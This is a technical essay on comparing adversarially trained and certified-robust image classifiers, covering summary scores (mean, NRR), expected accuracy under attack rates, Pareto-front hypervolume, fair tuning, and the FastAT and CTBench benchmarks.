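The simpler score is the mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, or (c + r)/2. The alternative is the natural-robustness ratio (NRR), which Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, introduced along with a training method called CURE. Despite its name, NRR is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

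NRR = 2·c·r / (c + r)

Wang and Liu report both scores for every network in their 2025 comparison, with AutoAttack accuracy as r.

If M is the ordinary mean, the formula can also be written as

NRR = M − (c − r)² / (4M)

so NRR is the mean minus a penalty for the gap between the two accuracies. Gowda and colleagues interpret a low NRR as a sign that a network may favour one accuracy over the other, but it can also mean that both are low. A network that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image has 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy, which is perfectly balanced, and its NRR is 10.

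A network that dominates another has both the higher mean and the higher NRR, so nobody needs a score to rank those two. Scores only make a difference when neither network dominates. The 2019 TRADES sweep on a ResNet-18 is such a case, because each of its ten settings has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than the one before. These are the scores for seven of them, calculated from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report:

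| β | Mean | NRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.92 | 41.11 |
| 0.2 | 63.64 | 53.07 |
| 1 | 65.85 | 59.04 |
| 2 | 66.72 | 61.59 |
| 3 | 66.75 | 62.38 |
| 4 | 66.58 | 62.57 |
| 5 | 66.18 | 62.53 |

Clean accuracy is highest at β = 0.1, the mean at β = 3, NRR at β = 4 and robust accuracy at β = 5. The "best" network from this one method therefore depends on which of these reasonable criteria is used.

The top two settings on each score are nearly tied. The mean at β = 3 is less than 0.03 points above the mean at β = 2, and the NRR at β = 4 is 0.04 above the NRR at β = 5. If the errors in clean and robust accuracy are independent, the spreads that Zhang and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of about 0.3 points in each of these differences, so another set of runs could easily reverse either ranking.

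A higher score also doesn't show that a method is better, because moving along a single method's curve changes the score too. Raising β from 1 to 4 adds 3.5 points to the NRR of TRADES. Adding Wang and Liu's loss term, RPAT, to ReBAT raised NRR by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. Researchers who want to rank methods by a score should compare each method's best score across its settings.

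### The price inside each score

The mean stays the same when a network gains one point of robust accuracy and loses one point of clean accuracy, so its price for a robust point is one clean point. The price under NRR follows from its two derivatives:

∂NRR/∂r = 2c² / (c + r)² and ∂NRR/∂c = 2r² / (c + r)²

Under NRR, one point of robust accuracy is worth (c/r)² points of clean accuracy, where c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy. That is about 2.8 clean points at 83% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and about 90 at 95% and 10%. NRR therefore gives more weight to gains in robust accuracy when it is low relative to clean accuracy.

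These ratios explain the table above. From β = 2 to β = 3, TRADES gains 1.04 robust points for each clean point it loses, just enough to raise the mean. From β = 3 to β = 4, it gains only 0.63, so the mean falls. NRR rises as long as the gain per clean point lost exceeds (r/c)², which is 0.37 at β = 4. The next increase in β gains only 0.33, so NRR falls.

Weighting clean and robust accuracy differently also changes the rankings in published comparisons. The table below shows CIFAR-10 results, with those for CURE and LAS-AT taken from Gowda and colleagues and the rest from Wang and Liu. LAS-AT uses a second network to choose the training attack for each image, and KD+SWA is Wang and Liu's name for properly learned smoothening (PLS).

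| Network and method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Mean | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CURE | 87.05% | 52.10% | 69.58 | 65.19 |
| WideResNet-34-10, LAS-AT | 85.24% | 53.58% | 69.41 | 65.79 |
| PreActResNet-18, KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 |
| PreActResNet-18, ReBAT with RPAT | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | 63.07 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 63.65 | 59.61 |
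| ResNet-18, TRADES with RPAT | 80.02% | 47.47% | 63.75 | 59.59 |

In each pair, one method has the higher mean and the other the higher NRR. LAS-AT has 1.5 points more robust accuracy than CURE and 1.8 points less clean accuracy, which gives CURE the higher mean and LAS-AT the higher NRR. Whether RPAT improves TRADES also depends on the score, although both differences are too small to mean much.

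The ranking by NRR also depends on the attack. In their main results, Gowda and colleagues calculate NRR from accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses gradients to search for a small successful perturbation. On the WideResNet, CURE then leads LAS-AT by 67.60 to 67.19, but with AutoAttack, LAS-AT leads and CURE falls to third. On a ResNet-18, CURE has the highest NRR under both attacks.

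The two scores can also rank settings of a single method differently. CURE updates only some of the network's parameters at each step, and α controls how much weight clean images get in that choice. On a ResNet-18, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased clean accuracy from 86.76% to 88.52% and lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 54.92% to 53.67%. The mean rose from 70.8 to 71.1, while NRR fell from 67.3 to 66.8.

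### Stating the probability of attack

Users can make the weighting of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r explicit by stating the share q of inputs they expect attackers to perturb. Expected accuracy is then (1 − q)·c + q·r, so one point of robust accuracy is worth q/(1 − q) points of clean accuracy. The mean of c and r is the special case q = 1/2. NRR has no fixed q, but near 83% clean and 50% robust accuracy it ranks small changes as expected accuracy would at q = c²/(c² + r²), or about 73%, which is more than most users would expect attackers to perturb.

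For the 2019 sweep, the setting with the highest expected accuracy changes with q as follows:

| Share of inputs attacked | Best β in the sweep |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | 0.1 |
| 14% to 27% | 0.2 |
| 27% to 34% | 1 |
| 34% to 49% | 2 |
| 49% to 61% | 3 |
| 61% to 75% | 4 |
| Above 75% | 5 |

The table leaves out β = 0.6, which is best only in a band about half a percentage point wide near 27%. The settings 0.4 and 0.8 are never best.

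Adversarial training may not be worthwhile at low q. Zhang and colleagues report 95.29% clean accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 trained without it. If that network's robust accuracy is zero, its expected accuracy is higher than that of their TRADES network at β = 1 until attackers perturb about 12% of inputs. The β = 6 network has the highest expected accuracy of the three only when attackers perturb more than 33% of inputs.

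These thresholds assume that a mistake under attack is as harmful as any other mistake. If it is k times as harmful, a robust point is worth k·q/(1 − q) clean points. With 1% of inputs attacked (q = 0.01) and k = 50, that is about 0.5 clean points, the same as for a user who weighs all mistakes equally and expects attacks on a third of the inputs. Both q and k are hard to estimate, but readers can dispute stated values and check whether the ranking changes over a plausible range.

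### Comparing two curves

Researchers can compare methods' robust accuracy at several matched levels of clean accuracy without deciding how much clean accuracy a gain in robust accuracy is worth. The levels have to lie in the range that both methods reach. To find a method's robust accuracy at a given level, a researcher can train an additional network or draw a straight line between the two nearest settings. The line gives a cautious estimate if the method's curve bulges outwards. Whatever the curve's shape, choosing between the two networks at random can achieve the accuracies on the line.

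It is best to report the gap at every level. In the invented example of crossing curves, the new method leads by an average of one point across the three levels, but that average would mislead a user who needs the most robust network.

Clean accuracy sometimes varies too little to compare robust accuracy at matched clean accuracy. In the MNIST sweep, it varies by only a quarter of a point over all ten values of β, so two methods might have almost the same clean accuracy everywhere. Comparing clean accuracy at matched robust accuracy has the same problem where robust accuracy barely changes. In both cases, a plot of the points with their uncertainties is more useful.

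Hypervolume summarises a whole front in one number. With two accuracies, it is the area of the region that the front dominates above a chosen reference point. A single network at (c, r) and a reference point at (c₀, r₀) give a rectangle with area (c − c₀)·(r − r₀). A second network adds only the part of its rectangle that the first doesn't cover.

The two WideResNet-34-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES are at (88.64, 49.14) and (84.92, 56.61). With a reference at (80, 40), the calculation is:

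- for β = 1, (88.64 − 80) · (49.14 − 40) = 78.97
- for the additional area from β = 6, (84.92 − 80) · (56.61 − 49.14) = 36.75

The total is about 115.7 squared percentage points. This area is useful only for comparison with another front's area measured from the same reference point.

The choice of reference point also implicitly favours some networks over others. With the reference at 80% clean accuracy, the β = 6 network alone has an area of 81.7 and the β = 1 network alone has 79.0. Moving the reference to 81% reverses the order, with areas of 65.1 and 69.8, because a higher clean reference removes a larger share of the area from networks with low clean accuracy.

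When two fronts cross, the choice of reference point can also change which has the larger area. In the invented crossing example, a reference at 70% clean and 40% robust accuracy gives the new method an area of 192 and the old one 186. Moving the reference to 60% clean accuracy gives the new method 312 and the old one 316. If one curve lies above the other throughout and researchers measure both equally densely, the upper one has at least as large an area from any reference, but the plot already shows which curve is higher.

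A front's area also grows with the number of networks on it. The next table uses the 2019 ResNet-18 sweep, with the reference point at (80, 40). Its last column also includes the area below the straight lines between neighbouring points, since choosing randomly between two networks can reach the points on the line between them.

| Settings of β included | Area | Area including the straight lines |
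|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 55.4 | 62.9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

The method and the range of β are the same in every row. A rival with the same curve as TRADES would appear 37% better if it were trained at five settings and TRADES at two. Counting the area under the lines reduces this false advantage to 9%, and training both at the same number of similarly spaced settings removes most of the rest.

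### Which settings to try

None of these summaries can correct for a badly measured curve. The trade-off parameter should cover a wide enough range for the methods to overlap in clean accuracy. At the robust end, the range should reach the point where robust accuracy stops rising, so that peak robustness can be compared.

Equal steps in the parameter don't produce equal steps along the curve. In the 2019 sweep, the four values of β from 0.4 to 1 cover 0.9 points of clean accuracy, while the step from 1 to 2 covers 1.8. A researcher can start with widely spaced values, each perhaps two or three times the last, and then train more networks where the gaps in clean or robust accuracy are largest.

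Extending a curve beyond its last measured point is risky. If the sweep had stopped at β = 0.2, a line through the points for β = 1 and β = 0.2 would predict 32.9% robust accuracy at 91.31% clean accuracy. The network trained with β = 0.1 has that clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is only 26.5%. At the other end, extrapolation would miss the peak after which more weight on robustness no longer helps. If two methods' curves don't overlap in clean accuracy, researchers need to train more networks before comparing the methods.

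### Retuning the rest of the recipe

A curve should show the best that a method can do at each level of clean accuracy, so researchers need to tune other settings as well as the trade-off parameter. For example, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* increased the weight decay in TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005. This raised clean accuracy by about 1 point and AutoAttack accuracy by about 4 points, which was enough to pass the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

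Those rounded gains fit the study's deeper network best. The detailed results at a radius of 8/255 include two ways of handling batch normalisation during the training attack:

| Network | Batch normalisation in the attack | Change in clean accuracy | Change in AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | Current batch | −0.46 | +2.89 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Stored averages | +0.31 | +2.26 |
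| WideResNet-34-20 | Current batch | +1.37 | +3.04 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | Stored averages | +0.95 | +3.80 |

In three of the four rows, the network with the higher weight decay dominates the other. The whole TRADES curve may therefore have been too low at the original setting, and trying other values of β would not have revealed this.

An inconsistent choice of weight decay can also decide a comparison between methods. The study's results for the WideResNet-34-10, with current-batch statistics throughout, allow four comparisons between TRADES and PGD adversarial training. Each cell gives the lead of TRADES in AutoAttack accuracy:

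| | PGD adversarial training, weight decay 0.0002 | PGD adversarial training, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight decay 0.0002 | +2.22 | −1.25 |
| TRADES, weight decay 0.0005 | +5.11 | +1.64 |

TRADES has 1.6 to 2.1 points less clean accuracy than PGD training in all four comparisons. Its robust accuracy ranges from 1.25 points below PGD training's to 5.11 points above, even though neither loss changes. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for their stronger PGD baseline, so the combination least favourable to TRADES has occurred in practice.

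The best value of one setting can also depend on another. With batches of 512 images and the usual learning rate of 0.1, a WideResNet-34-10 in the same study reached 50.17% accuracy under PGD-10. Scaling up the learning rate in proportion to the batch size raised this to 55.49%. The best weight decay or learning rate might also change with β. The study doesn't test this, so it is safer to retune at several points on the curve, or at least at both ends.

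*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied the perturbation size only for training images near the decision boundary, defined as those for which an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could change the model's prediction. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this changed clean accuracy but had little effect on robust accuracy. A sweep that changes the radius for all images at once would miss these combinations of clean and robust accuracy.

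Every method should get the same limited amount of retuning. In the study on PAC-Bayesian bounds, researchers tried seven values for the new term's weight but only one for the baseline's β. Even if all seven values were equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the best score would by chance be 0.4 points above their true value on average. That is at least as large as many published improvements.

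An equal budget can mean the same number of training runs or the same computing time, and the two can differ a lot. LIET, a fast single-step method, takes about 37% as long to train on CIFAR-10 as PGD adversarial training with weight averaging. With equal computing time, researchers could try nearly three LIET settings for each PGD setting. Either rule is defensible if researchers state which one they used. Automated searches over several objectives can use the budget more efficiently than a fixed grid.

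### Attacks, selection and repeated runs

A researcher should test every point on every curve with the same strong attack. A weak attack can change the direction of a curve, as the results that Zhang and colleagues give for their two TRADES networks show:

| Attack | β = 1 | β = 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% | +7.53 |
| PGD-20 | 49.14% | 56.61% | +7.47 |
| MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum | 51.26% | 57.95% | +6.69 |
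| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary | 59.10% | 61.38% | +2.28 |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% | −2.79 |

Under the C&W attack in this test, the β = 1 network dominates the β = 6 network, because the attack is so ineffective that its results mostly follow clean accuracy. But when Gowda and colleagues evaluated TRADES on the same architecture and dataset with an attack of the same name, they measured 54.29% accuracy. Two results aren't comparable just because their attacks share a name, since step counts and other details can matter just as much. AutoAttack has the advantage here because its settings are fixed.

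Researchers should choose training settings and checkpoints on images outside the test set, because choosing on test images inflates the results. However, a small validation set gives noisy estimates. When accuracy is around 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000. Comparing two networks on the same images cancels part of this error, but 1,000 images are still too few to reliably separate settings that differ by a few tenths of a point. It is better to keep all settings that are close to the front on the validation images and report test results for each.

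Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gap is noise, and the noise affects both axes. If the curve gains ρ robust points per clean point lost, and the two accuracies vary independently with standard deviations σ_c and σ_r, then robust accuracy at a matched clean accuracy has an uncertainty of about

√( σ_r² + (ρ·σ_c)² )

In the 2019 sweep, this is about 0.5 points at β = 3 and about 1.2 points at β = 0.2, where the curve is much steeper. Small differences between methods are therefore harder to detect at β = 0.2. The independence assumption fails if runs with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower robust accuracy. The runs then vary partly along the curve, so the true uncertainty is smaller. Researchers can avoid the assumption by matching clean accuracy separately for each seed and then averaging the gaps.

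An average over training runs can also be far from the result of any single run. In the 2026 FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao report a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% for the single-step method ELLE on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures. Such a collapse is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. Here, a user would learn much more from separate results for each run than from an average point on the curve.

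### A controlled benchmark with one setting per method

Pan and Yao designed their benchmark to remove differences unrelated to the training method. They implemented all 21 methods in one codebase and trained each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, without additional data. All methods use a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. They also share the same optimiser, a weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and a schedule of 100 epochs.

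For each run, Pan and Yao select the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. They measure its accuracy on clean images, under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, under AutoAttack and under an attack called CR. They also record training time and memory, and repeat everything with three seeds. This meets most of the requirements above, but there is no sweep over a trade-off parameter.

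Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for five of the methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.35% / 44.33% | 59.11% / 21.44% | 51.37% / 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% |
| GAT | 85.10% / 49.15% | 65.52% / 22.06% | 57.33% / 11.33% |
| SSAT | 84.80% / 38.33% | 66.79% / 18.83% | 59.82% / 11.94% |
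| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or exceed the robustness of PGD adversarial training with much less computation. The gains over plain PGD adversarial training are large, but no other method has higher AutoAttack accuracy than the version with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET's AutoAttack accuracy is 0.11 points higher than that version's, which is within the noise, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The saving in time is much clearer, since LIET needed 40% of the training time there.

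The choice of PGD baseline matters because weight averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods, yet they list PGD adversarial training with and without it as separate entries. If the other methods all use it, the fair comparison is with the weight-averaged version of PGD training.

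On clean and AutoAttack accuracy, the Pareto front contains three of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. Only PGD adversarial training with weight averaging is on all three fronts. The methods share the same architecture, data and schedule, so those factors can't explain the gaps between them. The fronts are a sound shortlist for a user who wants to train with this recipe and the benchmark's settings.

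Choosing from the shortlist again requires deciding how much weight to give clean accuracy relative to robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GAT has the highest mean of the two, at 67.1, compared with 66.4 for PGD with weight averaging. But weight-averaged PGD has a higher NRR than GAT, at 62.6 compared with 62.3. GAT has the higher expected accuracy of the two methods until attackers perturb about 67% of the inputs.

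The fronts can't establish which method has the better curve. On CIFAR-10, GAT has 2.7 points more clean accuracy than the weight-averaged PGD baseline and 1.3 points less robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it has 9.3 points more clean accuracy and 8.4 points less robust accuracy. The same setting gives GAT quite different trade-offs relative to the baseline on the two datasets. A different weight on its regularisation term might lower its clean accuracy to the baseline's on Tiny-ImageNet, and only then would the comparison show whether GAT is more or less robust.

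A shared recipe can also suit some methods better than others. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, networks with certain activation functions needed a weight decay of 0.00005 and did much worse at 0.0005, the value that worked well for the standard ReLU. A benchmark that fixed 0.0005 for all of them would have underestimated several. Training methods may also differ in the settings they need, so a method's position in the FastAT Benchmark partly reflects how well the shared recipe suits it.

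Adding the missing sweep would be feasible on the smallest dataset. Training each of the 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes a little over 17 hours in total on Pan and Yao's hardware. Five settings per method with three seeds each would take about 11 days on a single graphics card, plus time for AutoAttack and any retuning.

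## What changed when certified training methods were ranked by whole curves?

Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified training methods for both clean and certified accuracy, the kind of sweep that the FastAT Benchmark lacks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, newer methods lost most of their lead over older ones. At smaller radii, the two newer methods stayed ahead, but neither was best everywhere.

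### The four methods and their trade-off parameters

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have ranges with centres c and half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and bias b outputs ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on both ends of each range. The final ranges give a lower bound on the right class's lead over every other class, and the loss at these bounds, L_ver, is at least as large as the true worst loss within the radius. The bound is loose because IBP doesn't track how values depend on each other. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, IBP gives both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ the range −2 to 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but IBP gives it the range −4 to 4. Training on L_ver therefore pushes the network towards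 weights that keep the ranges narrow, which lowers clean accuracy.

Each of the four methods has a setting that relaxes the constraint:

- **IBP** can mix in the loss on clean images: κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver. At κ = 1 this is ordinary training.
- **CROWN-IBP** uses the same κ but computes tighter bounds for the network's final output. It approximates each ReLU by straight lines instead of treating all values as independent.
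- **SABR** runs a PGD attack and applies IBP only to a small box around the image that the attack finds. The box has half-width τ · ε, so a τ near 0 gives something close to PGD adversarial training.
- **MTL-IBP** mixes the loss under a PGD attack, L_adv, with the IBP loss: α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

In MTL-IBP, L_adv is a lower estimate of the worst-case loss and L_ver is an upper one, so α sets where the training loss falls between them.

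The original version of IBP lowered κ from 1 to 0 while the training radius grew. Later papers kept κ at 0 throughout training, which removed the method's main trade-off parameter. Comparisons with newer methods then used an IBP baseline that nobody had tuned for clean accuracy.

### Tuning for certified accuracy alone

Papers on certified training also often compared methods unfairly, because they copied rivals' results from earlier publications even though the verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning differed. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues put the methods into one codebase and tuned each with a grid search, which took up to 250 evaluations by Kaulen and colleagues' count. Mao and colleagues' stated goal was the highest certified accuracy, and they treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus.

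The results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 reflect that goal. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Method | Earlier published result | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% |

Only IBP improved both certified and clean accuracy. The other three methods gained 0.8 to 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 1.3 to 3.9 points of clean accuracy, so their gains could come from moving along the same trade-off curve.

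The benchmark showed that uneven tuning had exaggerated some of the recent progress. In earlier results at 8/255, MTL-IBP led IBP by 0.47 points in certified accuracy. When both methods were tuned the same way, the lead was 0.13 points, less than the variation between training runs.

Mao and colleagues also drew trade-off curves for SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, but didn't use them to rank methods. Relaxing the IBP constraint raised both accuracies at first, but past a certain point clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell sharply. So these curves bend back at the robust end, as the TRADES curve does at high β.

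### Searching for both accuracies at once

Kaulen and colleagues replaced the grid with multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. One search goes as follows:

1. Train ten networks with randomly chosen settings and measure their clean and certified accuracy.
2. Fit a statistical model to each accuracy. The model predicts the accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
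3. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest expected gain in hypervolume, the area that the front dominates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has used 100 trials.

They ran three such searches per method and benchmark, each with a different random seed, and merged the fronts. Each search covered 12 to 14 settings at once, including the trade-off parameters, the learning rate, the training radius, the length of the training phases and the strength of the PGD attack.

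A complete verifier can in principle determine whether a network is robust on any given image, but one image can take many minutes. Kaulen and colleagues therefore used three faster verifiers during the search, although these leave many robust images unproved. They ran the complete verifier only on networks from the final fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When a front had more than five networks, they grouped near-identical ones and verified one from each group.

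The benchmarks were CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. All main results use CNN7, the seven-layer network that is standard in this field. The next table compares the single points from CTBench with points that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts for this comparison:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
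|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 → 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 → 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 → 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 → 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 → 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 → 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 → 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 → 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 → 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 → 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 → 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 → 39.75 / 30.67 |

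Kaulen and colleagues made 24 such comparisons, 12 with CTBench and 12 with earlier papers. In 19 of them, the new point dominates the published one. Four of the five exceptions are SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255, where the search mostly found points with higher clean accuracy but slightly lower certified accuracy.

CROWN-IBP made the largest gain at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues report that it improved clean accuracy by nearly 6 points over the best published result, 71.52%. But the CROWN-IBP result they compare with it has 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, which are gains of 5.3 and 5.9 points respectively.

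SABR gains even more on Tiny ImageNet, with 11.5 points more clean accuracy and 6.5 points more certified accuracy than in CTBench. The difference is probably due to box size. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published values of τ and used 0.4 here, while the SABR networks on the new front use 0.001 or 0.002. If SABR's curve also bends back on this dataset, the published setting was well past the bend, and a much smaller box improved both accuracies.

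For IBP and CROWN-IBP, much of the change comes from κ, the weight on the clean loss. CTBench tried only weights up to 0.3, and its best networks for these two methods used a weight of 0. Kaulen and colleagues list settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In those networks κ was still above 0.4 at the end of training, so a search restricted to small κ would have missed them.

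### Which methods form the joint front

Kaulen and colleagues then pooled the fronts of all four methods. The table gives the two ends of each method's own front, from the network with the highest clean accuracy to the one with the highest certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 to 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 to 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 to 31.92 / 21.82 |
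| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 to 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 to 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 to 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 to 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 to 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 to 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 to 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 to 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 to 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the joint front. SABR is stronger at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR's advantage is better supported than MTL-IBP's. One SABR network, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats MTL-IBP's network with the highest clean accuracy by 0.4 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.12 points above SABR's. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences of more than 0.5 points as significant, so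 the two methods are tied there. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by 1.8 points.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the joint front. The networks with the highest clean accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, and SABR and MTL-IBP do better at high certified accuracy, but the differences are modest. In CTBench, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP at about the same certified accuracy. On the new fronts, the gap is 1.6 points between two comparable networks, one trained with IBP (52.59% clean, 35.09% certified) and one with MTL-IBP (54.18% clean, 35.27% certified). Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first IBP methods. They found a similar pattern on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP reached nearly the same trade-offs.

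### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings for their main results by accuracy on the test images, which they acknowledge is a flaw. The practice is common in this field, and they followed it so that their results would be comparable with published ones. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside as validation images for choosing settings, and used the test images only at the end. The fronts tuned on test images dominated those tuned on validation images for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255.

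Published certified accuracies therefore probably overestimate performance on new images. The size of the overestimate is harder to judge. If the networks in the repeated searches trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, part of the gap is due to having less training data rather than to selection.

The flaw matters more for the comparison with older papers than for the comparison among the four methods. Each of the four was tested with 300 settings, which gave each 300 chances to benefit from luck on the test images, but the results in older papers may come from far fewer settings.

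Luck in training also affects the fronts, since each setting had only one run during the search. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen CIFAR-10 settings at 2/255 with three seeds, some average results dominated others, so not all of the settings belonged on the front. They based their threshold for a significant difference on the largest standard deviation they observed, 0.5 points. This threshold is lenient for the noisiest settings, because the difference between two single runs with that standard deviation has a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

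### What the comparison cost

Across the three main benchmarks, the searches took about 7,500 hours and complete verification about 7,200. Together they would take about 20 months on a single H100 graphics card. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took more than four times as long as the search, while on Tiny ImageNet the search took three times as long as verification.

Shorter time limits would save much of the verification time. Lowering the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the time for SABR's front at 2/255 from 1,585 to 227 hours, and for MTL-IBP's from 1,311 to 208. Certified accuracies fell, but the fronts kept mostly the same networks. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues found it riskier to shorten the search, because although 50 trials per seed often gave a good approximation, some fronts improved noticeably after 75.

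Researchers who already have well-tuned settings may not need a full search. Kaulen and colleagues also took the published settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and varied only α, over 20 values. When evaluated with a verifier that needs little compute, the full search produced a front that was competitive with this sweep at both radii and better in places at 2/255. So for MTL-IBP, 20 networks came close to what the search achieved with 300, but they relied on settings that someone had already tuned.

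### How far the ranking can be trusted

The search covered only part of each curve. To avoid using trials on networks of little interest, Kaulen and colleagues required at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255, and set lower floors on the other benchmarks. They applied the certified accuracy floor to results from verifiers that need little compute, which can be far below the final results. SABR's front at 2/255 ends at 83.10% clean accuracy, where the complete verifier still certifies 60% of images. The floor might have excluded good SABR or MTL-IBP networks beyond that point.

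The search's lower limit on α may also have cut MTL-IBP's front short. The limit was 0.001, and the MTL-IBP networks with the highest clean accuracy at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet have an α that rounds to 0.001. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's front stops at 39.80% clean accuracy and SABR's starts at 40.61%, so the two don't overlap in clean accuracy. SABR's advantage at high clean accuracy there could mean that MTL-IBP does worse at 41% clean accuracy, or only that the search excluded the smaller values of α needed to reach it.

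Cheap verification doesn't suit all methods equally well. Mao and colleagues give results for two verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

| Training method | Certified by a cheap verifier (CROWN-IBP) | Certified by a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The fast verifier ranks the three methods in the reverse of the correct order. Kaulen and colleagues also used CROWN, a tighter verifier that narrows the gap. They compared its ranking of the networks on each front with the complete verifier's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.76 over all methods and benchmarks, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. For these methods, the search may have missed networks that the complete verifier would have rated highly, so their true curves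 may lie further out.

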